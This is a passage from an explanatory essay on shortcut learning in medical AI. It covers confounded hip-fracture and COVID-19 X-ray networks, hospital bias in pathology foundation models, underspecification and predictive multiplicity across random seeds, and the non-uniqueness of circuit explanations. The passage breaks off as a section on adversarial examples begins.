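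| How the films without fractures were chosen | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched for age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched for body mass index, pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
| Also matched for hospital variables such as scanner, department and order priority | 0.52 |

The last score has a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the network may have done no better than chance. Neither a held-out test nor balancing the patients by age and sex would have revealed this. A separate model given only the hospital variables predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, better than the network given the hip image.

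Networks may still be able to detect fractures despite this result. Badgeley and colleagues wanted to compare many models quickly, so they used a network already trained on everyday photographs and reduced its output to ten numbers per X-ray that captured as much of the variation between films as possible. The scanner was the largest source of variation and the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers. The model therefore had little information about anything else, and only 572 training films showed a fracture.

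They ran the same matched test on a network that William Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. Gale's network first cropped each image to the hip joint, which removed the edges where markers usually appear, and it kept far more detail. It was also trained on twice as many films, 12% of which showed fractures. The Adelaide records contained fewer variables to match on, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that the network's rule doesn't rely on confounders, but a network that depended heavily on the recorded variables would have lost accuracy.

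A fracture is more likely when an order is marked "priority", and Badgeley and colleagues accept that a system acting entirely on its own can use such a feature if it helps. They worry about a doctor who already knows that the patient is elderly and has fallen. If the network has picked up the same facts from the image, a doctor who adds its score to those facts counts them twice.

They simulated such a doctor with a formula that treats the network's score and the patient's details as independent evidence. The formula scored 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from the image and the details together and 0.79 for the details alone. Double counting lost part of the benefit in this simulation, but the simulated doctor still did better with the network's advice than without it.

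### COVID-19 networks and the films they learned from

In 2020, many teams built networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, but few X-rays of patients with the disease were available. Teams commonly took positive films from a public collection on GitHub, which volunteers had assembled largely from figures in scientific papers, and negative films from the old NIH archive. Every systematic difference between the two sources then separated positive from negative films perfectly. Zech's hospitals differed in their rates of disease, but here a network could label every film correctly just by identifying its source.

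DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this design with 408 COVID-positive X-rays and 112,120 negative ones. They had to train the networks themselves because, as DeGrave told Physics World, researchers usually published instructions for making a model rather than the model itself. The networks did well on held-out X-rays but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

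DeGrave and colleagues expected networks trained on the Spanish films to do better, because one research team had published both the positive and negative films, and all of them came from one region. But these networks also did well on held-out films and badly on the other dataset. They could apparently tell the positive and negative collections apart because the negative films came from a single hospital, the positive ones came from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

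Simpler models showed the same gap, which suggests that the networks' complexity didn't cause it. A difference in what "COVID-19" meant in the two datasets also seems an unlikely cause. A patient can test positive and still have normal-looking lungs, but the gap remained when a film counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the picture. DeGrave and colleagues also tested the markers directly by swapping them between a positive and a negative film. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative film and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size. Only four of these swaps raised the odds by more than the marker swap had, and none lowered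 them by more. The figures are weak evidence of the average effect because they come from one pair of films, but the marker plainly affected the predictions for that pair.

The researchers also trained a second kind of network to redraw negative films so that they looked positive, and positive films so that they looked negative. It changed the markers and borders, but it also made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. The data therefore contained real signs of disease, and the networks had probably learned some of them alongside the shortcuts.

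Half of the performance survived in Spain, but DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the performance came from signs of the disease. Networks can detect a patient's sex from an X-ray, and whether the beam passed from front to back or back to front, even at new hospitals. If men caught COVID-19 more often in both places, a network could use sex as a clue and still pass the outside test. Patients' positions also differed between positive and negative films in similar ways in both datasets. The conclusion seems plausible, but the experiments show only that such clues could also have worked in Spain, and do not measure how much they contributed.

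Another way to look for shortcuts is to examine the dataset before training a diagnostic network on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* describes detectors that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If a detector can separate the positive films from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, and none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. This is encouraging, but the three datasets could still contain shortcuts that no detector was built to find.

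DeGrave and Janizek advised that every hospital in a study should supply X-rays of patients with and without the disease. Zech's experiment suggests that this is not quite enough, because both of his hospitals did so and the hospital stopped being a useful clue only when their rates of disease were equal.

### Shortcuts inherited from foundation models

Many teams now start from a foundation model instead of training an image network from scratch. Somebody else has already trained this model on a very large collection of images, usually without disease labels. The model turns an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a team with a few hundred labelled images can train a small classifier on those numbers. Whatever the foundation model has learned to emphasise or ignore affects every classifier built on it.

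In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 using representations from PubMedCLIP, a foundation model trained to match medical images with their captions. They combined X-rays from the NIH and GitHub collections, as the COVID-19 teams had done. The classifier's accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over patients with and without COVID-19.

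Splitting the result by source showed that the classifier got every NIH film right but diagnosed COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 GitHub test patients (40%) who did not have it. With so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, and even 20% would be far too high for a diagnostic tool.

The fault could have arisen in the small classifier or in the foundation model. To find out, Kauffmann and colleagues used a method that shows which parts of two images make a model represent them as similar. For pairs of COVID-19 films, the similarity came from written annotations. Nobody had trained PubMedCLIP to detect COVID-19, so its emphasis on writing predated the classifier.

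This tendency comes from training the model to match images with their captions, because writing in an image often helps with the match. CLIP, the general-purpose model from which PubMedCLIP was made, had the same tendency with photographs of trucks. A classifier built on CLIP recognised garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner, and its accuracy over eight kinds of truck fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when the researchers put the logo on every image. Two foundation models trained by another method, which compares cropped versions of the same picture, were almost unaffected by the logo, but they represented photographs of fish largely by the people in them. For one of these models, BarlowTwins, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% on a set in which every photograph contained a person.

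Kauffmann and colleagues repaired CLIP by removing the internal units that responded most strongly to text, which brought accuracy on the images with logos back up to 85.0%. They argue for making such repairs in the foundation model, because otherwise every team that uses it has to find and fix the same fault. But a feature that acts as a shortcut in one task may be needed for another. A hospital that wanted to sort scanned documents, for example, would need the model's ability to read.

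### Measuring how strongly tissue images carry the hospital's mark

Foundation models are now common in pathology, where doctors diagnose cancer by examining thin, stained slices of tissue. Laboratories cut, stain and scan the slices differently. Pathologists learn to ignore these differences, but a model trained to capture any difference between images is not taught to ignore them.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed a way of measuring how much the laboratory matters to a model. They took 2,000 small patches of tissue, covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. A foundation model gives each patch a representation, which can be treated as a point in space. They found the 50 nearest neighbours of each point and calculated

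*R* = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same medical centre),

adding up each count over all patches. If on average 30 of a patch's 50 neighbours share its cancer type and 40 share its centre, *R* is 0.75, and the model has arranged the patches more by centre than by disease. Of the ten models they tested, only one, Virchow2, scored above 1, with 1.2. A model called Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A simple classifier could read the medical centre from Phikon-v2's representations with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

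De Jong and colleagues also showed how this leads to mistakes. They classified each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours and looked at the neighbours responsible for wrong answers. If the centre made no difference, about 20% of those neighbours would have come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. The classifier's wrong answers were therefore partly predictable from the centre and the cancers common among its slides.

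A larger study by Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), tested 20 foundation models on PathoROB, a public benchmark with tissue from 34 medical centres. PathoROB uses a revised index on which 1 means full robustness, so its scores cannot be compared with the earlier ones. The models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which reviews an earlier version of the study. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where much of the team works, reports that the hospital could be identified from the models' representations with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital whose slides the classifier had learned to associate with healthy tissue.

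Models trained on more data tended to be more robust, as did models that had learned from written reports as well as images. Kömen and colleagues also tried two corrections that do not require retraining the foundation model. One adjusts the images' colours to a common standard, and the other removes differences between centres from the model's representations. Both helped, but the models still lost some accuracy across centres even when the team combined the two corrections.

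A representation that contains information about the hospital is not necessarily harmful. If every hospital in the training slides has the same mix of diseases, the hospital does not help predict the disease, and the classifier is unlikely to rely on it. The index is therefore better understood as a measure of vulnerability. Even a high score does not guarantee that a classifier will ignore the hospital. Virchow2 sorts tissue mainly into tumour and normal, but within each group it still sorts by hospital, and a classifier trained on badly unbalanced slides could use that information.

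Later work has quickly improved the scores. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), further training raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 and improved their performance on other tasks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports gains for every model tested, with scores levelling off near 0.9. On one dataset, the models became slightly worse at grouping tissue of the same class.

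*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* tested models on slides of soft-tissue tumours, deliberately varying the stain and scanner. Several models still performed well, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. This does not contradict the PathoROB results, because hospitals also differ in how surgeons remove the tissue and how laboratories preserve and slice it, and the experiment did not test those differences.

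By late 2026 this particular problem looked measurable and partly fixable, because researchers had identified the medical centre as the thing to measure and had collected slides of the same disease from several centres. A model with an index of 0.9 could still depend on some other irrelevant property that nobody has put in a benchmark.

### A shortcut that works at every hospital

Some pathology networks are trained to predict biomarkers, molecular features of a tumour that help doctors choose a treatment. Laboratories normally measure biomarkers with molecular tests, and predicting them from an ordinary stained slide would be faster and cheaper. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) examined such networks across several types of cancer. They found that biomarkers in the training data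 were strongly associated with one another and with features such as the tumour's grade, a measure of how abnormal its cells look. The networks had learned these associations, so their accuracy for one biomarker varied substantially with the patient's other biomarkers and with grade.

Fayyaz Minhas, who worked on the study, compared this to judging a restaurant by the queue outside, which is informative but does not show what is happening in the kitchen (*Research suggests AI pathology models may take unreliable shortcuts to identify cancer biomarkers*, The ASCO Post).

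An invented example shows how such a network can score well and still be unable to replace the molecular test. Suppose that 75 of 100 high-grade tumours have a biomarker, and 25 of 100 low-grade tumours do. A network that recognises only grade, and predicts "present" for every high-grade tumour and "absent" for every low-grade one, is right for 150 of the 200 patients, or 75%. But it is wrong for all 25 patients whose high-grade tumours lack the biomarker and all 25 whose low-grade tumours have it. It cannot tell which high-grade tumours have the biomarker, whereas a molecular test can, because it measures the biomarker itself.

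The real networks did better than this, but sometimes only slightly. For certain biomarkers their accuracy was slightly above 80%, compared with about 75% for grade alone, according to ICT&Health's *AI cancer prediction models may rely on visual shortcuts*. Pathologists already assess grade routinely, so the networks would give a hospital only about five percentage points of extra accuracy. Reporting only the 80% would make them look much more useful than they were. Accuracy also fell substantially when the researchers tested the networks only on patients who were alike in some respect, such as those with high-grade breast cancer.

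Testing at another hospital would probably not have exposed this. A metal token means something different in Indiana, but the association between grade and a biomarker comes largely from the biology of the tumour and is likely to hold there too. Because grade is a real property of the disease, whether it counts as a shortcut depends on the task. A network can reasonably use grade to help decide which patients should have a molecular test first, and Dawood and colleagues think the present networks could support this kind of triage. To replace the molecular test, however, a network has to tell apart patients whose tumours have the same grade.

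### What outside tests and subgroup tests can find

Researchers who test a network at outside hospitals don't have to guess its shortcut in advance. The Indiana films would have revealed a problem even if Zech and colleagues had never heard of metal tokens. But an outside test covers only the ways in which those hospitals differ from the ones that supplied the training data, so its coverage depends on the number of hospitals rather than the number of films. Suppose a network does well at all of 10 hospitals chosen at random. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, it could still fail at up to 26% of hospitals, and testing it on more films from the same 10 would not lower that figure.

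Tests at other hospitals also miss shortcuts that come from practices common to all hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs in the NIH archive include the tube. Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to look for the tube. It might then do well at many hospitals but still miss untreated collapsed lungs in the emergency department.

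Splitting the results by a suspected variable, or matching patients on it, can catch this kind of shortcut. For example, an auditor could test the network only on patients without tubes. Both methods work only if somebody suspects the variable and has a record of it. Badgeley and colleagues had 19 variables besides fracture because they could use Mount Sinai's own records. They note that the largest public X-ray datasets omit details of the scanner and the hospital's procedures, so an outside auditor who suspected the scanner could not check.

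The data must also include cases in which the variable would predict the wrong diagnosis. Kauffmann and colleagues discovered the 40% error rate only because the GitHub collection happened to include some patients without COVID-19. If they had used only its COVID-positive films, as DeGrave and colleagues did to imitate earlier teams, a classifier that recognised only the source would have classified every film in both collections correctly, and splitting the results by source would not have revealed the problem.

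Checking many variables at once uses up data quickly. Nineteen yes-or-no variables have 524,288 possible combinations, and Badgeley's matching reduced a test set of 5,970 films to 411. An auditor therefore usually has to choose between checking a few variables thoroughly and checking many roughly.

Methods that show which parts of an image a network used can suggest variables nobody had thought of, as they did with the token and the written annotations. They work best when the clue is a visible object in one place, though they can mislead even then. They help less with the subtle differences spread across Zech's X-rays, or with the patient's race, which networks can identify from an X-ray although radiologists cannot.

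Even if a hospital's tests on its own patients justify trusting a network, the network's accuracy may depend on the hospital's scanners without the staff knowing it. Suppose Mount Sinai replaced the portable scanners in its emergency department with the type used on its wards. A network that had learned to associate the ward scanners with pneumonia would then assign emergency patients a higher risk of the disease, although they were no sicker than before. The staff who ordered the new scanners would have no reason to expect them to affect diagnoses.

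## Equally accurate networks with different rules, and one network with many explanations

Developers can train the same design of network on the same data twice and get two different decision rules. The computer sets the network's initial weights at random and usually shuffles the training examples too. A single number, the random seed, determines both. Nobody has a medical reason to choose one seed over another, so the choice should not affect a network's output for a patient. To test whether it does, D'Amour and colleagues retrained networks many times, mostly changing only the seed.

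### The set of near-optimal predictors

Training tries to find a predictor *f* with a low risk, which is its average error on the population *P* that supplied the training data:

*R*(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)].

Here *X* is an input, *Y* is the right answer and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. A held-out test estimates this quantity. If *R*₀ is the lowest risk that any predictor of the chosen design can reach, and ε is a difference too small to care about, the near-optimal set is

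*F*\* = {*f* : *R*(*f*) ≤ *R*₀ + ε}.

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many members of *F*\*. This matters only if those members behave differently on some population other than *P*. Neither training nor the held-out test covers such a population.

Very simple models can have this problem. One example from D'Amour and colleagues uses the standard equations for an epidemic, with two unknowns, β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and *D*, the number of days that person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine only that difference. Two invented diseases, one with β = 1.3 and *D* = 1 and the other with β = 0.35 and *D* = 20, would both grow at a rate of 0.3 a day and produce the same early counts. But the equations imply that about 3% of the population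 will be infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 58% at the peak of the second. A computer fitting the equations to the early counts could produce either forecast, depending on the values from which it starts searching.

### Three kinds of stress test

A stratified test splits the test data by some property and compares the results, as when an auditor scores a network separately on each hospital's films. A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as photographs from a new camera. A contrastive test changes one thing in each input and checks whether the prediction changes when it shouldn't, as when the left-right markers on two X-rays were swapped.

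D'Amour and colleagues looked for signs of underspecification, meaning networks that did about equally well on the ordinary test but differed from one another on a stress test. If all the networks did badly on the stress test, that would not be a sign of underspecification.

### What changed when only the seed changed

They first trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in their random starting weights for the last stage of training. On 3,712 ordinary test images, the copies had similar AUCs. On 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data, the AUCs varied more, by an amount that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Two of the copies were equally well calibrated on each of the four familiar cameras, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one. A clinic that bought one of these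 copies could not have told from the ordinary test how well it would work with the new camera.

The evidence from skin images is weaker. Ten copies of a network that names skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. For most types, the small number of images could explain the extra variation. For type IV, one of the darker types on the scale used, chance would produce as much variation about 3% of the time. But the researchers checked four types, and the probability that at least one would look this unusual by chance is about 11%.

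The health-record experiment used a published model that estimates, every six hours, whether a hospital patient will develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours. Doctors diagnose the injury from the level of creatinine in the blood. The records covered 703,782 patients. In the part set aside for testing, staff had taken about 653,000 creatinine samples between midnight and noon, mostly as routine, and 157,000 between noon and midnight, often because they were worried about a patient. Kidney injury accompanied about 9% of the later samples and 5–6% of the earlier ones, although the injury was about equally common at all hours. A model could therefore use the time of a blood test as a shortcut, which would fail if a hospital changed its rounds.

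D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks, using five seeds for each of three designs. They then shifted all the times in the test records, which had a small effect on the scores. Within each six-hour window, the gap between the best and worst networks grew from 1.1–1.2 points to 1.4–1.6, on a scale where the networks scored about 35. Much of that gap was between designs rather than seeds. When the researchers also removed the blood tests that were not part of a basic panel, scores fell further and spread out more.

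The seed mattered more for individual patients. Two networks of the same design, trained with different seeds, had almost the same overall score, but one changed its predicted risks far more than the other when the times moved. Both networks' predictions crossed the alarm threshold in many cases, mostly different ones.

The differences were larger for everyday photographs and for language. The language networks came from five full training runs of BERT, a widely used language model, each followed by 20 short runs on the task. To test for a gender shortcut, the researchers had each network rate how similar a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" was to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". They correlated the difference between the two ratings with the share of women in each occupation. A network that ignored gender would have a correlation near zero.

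| Task | Networks | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs | 50 | 75.9% right (standard deviation 0.1) | Pixelated photographs: 19.7% right (2.4) |
| The same, with a larger network | 30 | 86.2% right (0.1) | Photographs with altered contrast: 46.2% right (1.9) |
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 100 | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with women's share of jobs: 0.3 to 0.7 |
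| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% right | Correlation with women's share of jobs: 0.26 to 0.51 |

Earlier researchers had compared quite different kinds of pronoun model and found correlations between 0.31 and 0.55, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the model.

Ordinary test scores were little help in choosing among these networks. Accuracy on ordinary photographs had no clear relation to accuracy on distorted ones, and accuracy on pronouns was almost unrelated to reliance on gender. On pixelated photographs, averaging the predictions of all 50 networks, a common alternative to choosing one, was still less accurate than using the best single network. A developer could have found that network only by running the stress test.

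### When every accurate network uses the shortcut

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call a structural failure, in which a network has to use a shortcut to get the best score on the training population. Their example is a network that diagnosed skin cancer partly from the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they suspected. Doctors sometimes suspected a lesion because of things the photograph did not show, so a network that ignored the ink would have missed real information about the diagnosis.

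The asthma pattern was also a structural failure, since asthma patients did survive more often in the pneumonia records. The stars and moons were a case of underspecification, since shape and position both gave perfect answers. The near-optimal set *F*\* contains predictors that avoid the shortcut if the problem is underspecification, but none if the failure is structural and ε is small.

Removing a structural shortcut lowers the score on the ordinary test, but removing an underspecified one doesn't necessarily do so. When D'Amour and colleagues trained a kidney model without the time of day, it did just as well on the ordinary test, so the other networks had not needed that shortcut. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) found the same with a different kind of model in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*. They predicted ten-year survival for 85,432 men with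 prostate cancer, and an unconstrained model sometimes gave a better outlook for a more advanced stage. The researchers then asked clinicians which features should only raise or only lower the prediction. Building the answers into training did not reduce the model's performance.

If a developer retrains a network with ten random seeds and gets ten different responses to a stress test, the training procedure is underspecified. If all ten networks respond badly, the developer still cannot tell whether every network that is accurate on this data must use the shortcut or whether this network design happens to learn it every time.

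### Conflicting predictions for the same patient

Statisticians call the near-optimal set the Rashomon set. In Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950), witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime, and Leo Breiman borrowed the title in 2001 for models that fit the same data equally well. Predictive multiplicity occurs when such models give different predictions for the same person. It can occur without any stress test or distribution shift.

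Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, measure it with a conflict ratio. If *n*₁ models in the set answer yes for person *x* and *n*₀ answer no, the ratio is

*c*(*x*) = min(*n*₁, *n*₀) / (*n*₁ + *n*₀).

The ratio is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. The decision for a person with a ratio near 0.5 is in effect a coin toss, no matter how accurate the models are on average. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems a reason to disclose such conflicts, because it requires them to report accuracy for specific persons.

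High accuracy limits how often two models can disagree. Whenever they disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so two models that are each right 95% of the time can disagree on at most 10% of cases. How close real networks come to this limit has to be measured.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image. For the main experiment, they trained 50 copies of each of four designs on each kind of image, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer. They counted an image as affected unless all 50 copies gave the same diagnosis. The share of affected images ranged from 1.2%, for one design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasounds.

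The 50% includes every ultrasound on which even one of the 50 copies disagreed with the majority, and the test set had only 156 ultrasounds. Two copies chosen at random disagreed on about 11% of the ultrasounds and about 0.4% of the blood cells. The copies were "equally valid" only in the sense that the test set was too small to show a difference in overall accuracy. When Lockfisch and colleagues compared the ultrasound copies image by image, about 40% were distinguishable from the best one, so some of the conflict probably came from worse copies. Even so, a patient would have had roughly a one in nine chance of getting a different answer if the clinic had used another copy.

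Similarly accurate models don't always disagree so often. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) used records of 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons to build many similarly accurate models of who would return to prison. The models agreed on individuals much more often than they would in the mathematical worst case. But these were simple scoring systems with whole-number weights, which leave less room for different rules than a neural network does.

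Counts of disagreement between models that differ only in their random seeds may also be too low. Frohnapfel and colleagues made an artificial dataset in which half the points had labels that no model could predict, so a complete set of good models would split evenly on them. They trained 10,000 decision trees on one fixed sample, and the trees mostly agreed even on those points. Training just 200 trees on different resamples of the data revealed most of the disagreement. Neither D'Amour and colleagues nor Lockfisch and colleagues varied the training data in this way.

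### Disagreement as a warning

A hospital could use these conflicts by running several networks on every film and calling a doctor whenever they disagree. Lockfisch and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that two separately trained networks should disagree about as often as each is wrong, provided that the networks' combined confidence matches their accuracy. Their ultrasound networks fit this well: they were wrong 11.5% of the time on average and disagreed about 11% of the time. If the relation held everywhere, a hospital could estimate a network's error rate on its own patients before anyone knew the diagnoses.

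It does not hold everywhere. On ordinary test photographs, the 50 networks in the first row of the table were wrong 24% of the time, and a pair disagreed 16% of the time. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings, they were wrong 74% of the time and disagreed 51% of the time. Disagreement tripled, which would have been a useful warning. But it was still 23 percentage points below the error rate, so on average a pair must have given the same wrong answer on at least 23% of the photographs.

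The invented example of the hospital tag shows how this can become a complete failure. Suppose a second hospital uses ten networks, each of which follows either the lung shadow or the tag. As before, half the films there carry a meaningless tag.

| Networks that follow the tag | Films on which the ten disagree | Accuracy of a majority vote | Accuracy on films where all ten agree |
|---|---|---|---|
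| 0 | 0% | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 7 | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The warning works very well when the networks follow a mixture of rules. Even if seven of the ten follow the tag, doctors can read the disputed half of the films themselves and rely on the networks for the rest. But the ten networks agree on every film in both the top and bottom rows, so staff at the second hospital cannot tell these two cases apart until the diagnoses come in.

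Real networks can end up in the bottom row. Lockfisch and colleagues let groups of up to ten networks answer only when all agreed. This generally made the answers more accurate and more stable, but some chest X-rays got the same wrong answer whichever networks were in the group. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which covers networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns of the same problem in groups whose members have converged on similar solutions.

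Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, found that a shortcut can either increase or hide disagreement between networks. They trained groups of three networks to sort handwritten digits into three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9), then showed them zeros, which belong to none of the classes. Networks trained on plain digits had varying degrees of doubt about their answers and seldom contradicted each other completely. When nearly all the training images were coloured by class, the three networks contradicted each other on most of the zeros, each with near-total confidence. A single coloured pixel had a weaker effect. When every training image had the pixel, the disagreement faded as training went on, even though none of the three classes was correct for a zero.

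Developers can deliberately train networks to use different rules. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) describes a training method that rewards a group of networks for disagreeing on unlabelled images from outside the training population. Some members then stop relying on the shortcut, but the group's average accuracy on ordinary data falls as disagreement rises. The method needs images that separate the shortcut from the intended feature. A developer who has none can generate them with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. The paper's model produced new combinations of features even though it had learned only from images in which those features went together.

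### Many explanations of one small network

So far the uncertainty has been about which rule a training run will produce. A developer might try to avoid this uncertainty by inspecting the one network that will be used to find its rule. Méloux and colleagues tested whether the standard methods for doing this give a single answer.

The term identifiability comes from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Early case counts identify an epidemic's growth rate, for example, but not β or *D*. An explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the accepted criteria.

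One standard method begins by looking for a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that links the inputs to the output. A circuit is perfect if it gives the same answers as the whole network when everything else is removed. The 85 sub-networks found in the XOR network were perfect circuits. After finding a circuit, the researcher interprets it by assigning a simple operation to each unit, such as the logic gate AND, and checks that the unit's activations (the numbers it produces) are consistent with that operation.

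The other method starts with an algorithm and searches for the units that carry out each of its steps. Its test is stricter because the researcher intervenes in the network, running it on one input, replacing a unit's activation with the one it had for a different input, and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. A perfect score means the prediction is correct for every pair of inputs. In the same XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect-scoring ways to match their steps to units.

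They then repeated the search on many small networks trained to compute a single logic gate. As the two hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect placement. The circuit figures are underestimates because they left out the circuits with the most connections to keep the search manageable.

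### Two incompatible explanations of one circuit

Another XOR network in the paper had 59 perfect circuits, and one of these had 24 interpretations. This circuit has two units in its first layer and two in its second, which can be called P and Q. The interpretations that Méloux and colleagues list imply the following activations:

| Inputs | Activation of P | Activation of Q |
|---|---|---|
| One on, one off | below 0.151 | above 0.987 |
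| Both off | between 0.151 and 0.397 | between 0.777 and 0.987 |
| Both on | above 0.397 | below 0.777 |

To read a unit as a logic gate, a researcher has to choose a cut-off and treat activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. Each unit has three levels of activation, so there are two places to put the cut-off.

One explanation sets the threshold for P at 0.151 and for Q at 0.777. P is then 1 when the inputs match and 0 when they differ, and the output unit reverses P. Q is 0 only when both inputs are on, and the output unit does not use Q.

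Another explanation sets the thresholds at 0.397 for P and 0.987 for Q. Q is then 1 exactly when the inputs differ, and P is 1 only when both inputs are on. The output unit copies Q and ignores P.

Both explanations give the right output for all four inputs and are consistent with every activation in the table. But the answer reaches the output through P in one and through Q in the other, so they make opposite predictions about what would happen if somebody changed P but not Q.

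Intervening narrows the possible explanations but leaves more than one. For this network, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 formulas for XOR within their length limit. Four passed, and there were 12 ways in total to place their steps in the network. In one formula, the step that detects whether the inputs differ could be placed in either of two second-layer units and still get a perfect score.

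### Whether there has to be one explanation

One way to choose between explanations is to prefer the simplest. Méloux and colleagues found that this still left more than one, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation of how a network works.

Stricter criteria look more promising. The intervention test comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which in full requires an explanation to account for all the network's states, and researchers must justify leaving any part out. At least one of the two explanations above would fail this requirement. If changing P affects the output, the explanation that ignores P is wrong. If it doesn't, the output must depend on Q, and the explanation that ignores Q is wrong. Nobody has shown that such criteria would always leave exactly one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that this may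 be impossible.

The two explanations are equally good at predicting what the intact network will do with its four inputs, but not at predicting what it will do after someone edits it. Anyone who takes the pragmatic view that any explanation will do if it predicts behaviour therefore needs to specify which behaviour. Méloux and colleagues describe a recent dispute of this sort. Critics argued that one method of intervening on a network could activate pathways that normally lie dormant and so misrepresent how the network works. The method's defenders answered in part that its explanations still let people predict and control the network, which was what they wanted explanations for.

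Méloux and colleagues point out that rival accounts also coexist in physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms and predict the same experimental results. But physicists can prove that these two versions agree in general, while the XOR explanations have only been shown to agree on a handful of inputs.

Another objection is that these networks are tiny. When the researchers trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Large networks do many things at once, so they might have fewer explanations than their size suggests. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 perfect circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. If the whole network has any perfect circuit,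 it therefore has at least that many. Researchers who study the internals of language models cannot list every circuit, so they usually do not know how many alternatives there are to the one they found.

This is a smaller problem than it may seem for someone looking for a shortcut. Any rule that computes XOR must use both inputs, so all correct explanations include the same features and differ only in how the network uses them. An auditor who suspects that a network relies on a hospital tag can add the tag to a film or remove it and see whether the prediction changes, without choosing between circuits. The choice matters when someone wants to repair a network from the inside, as researchers did when they removed CLIP's text-sensitive units. An engineer who believed that the output doesn't depend on Q would expect to delete Q safely, but if the other explanation were right, deleting it would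 destroy the network's answer.

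## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

An auditor can test for a hospital tag because people can see and name it. Networks also use patterns that look like noise to people, or that people cannot see, and nobody would think to test for those. Researchers came across them through adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner describes a photograph of a panda that a network recognised correctly. After researchers changed the pixels by amounts too small to notice, the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

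An experiment in 2019 suggested that the patterns behind such mistakes are useful for classifying new images. Many researchers had thought the mistakes were a malfunction, in which the network reacted to random quirks of its training images. In that case, the patterns would have been useless for classifying new images, and a better training method might have removed them without reducing accuracy.

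### Useful features that a tiny change can reverse

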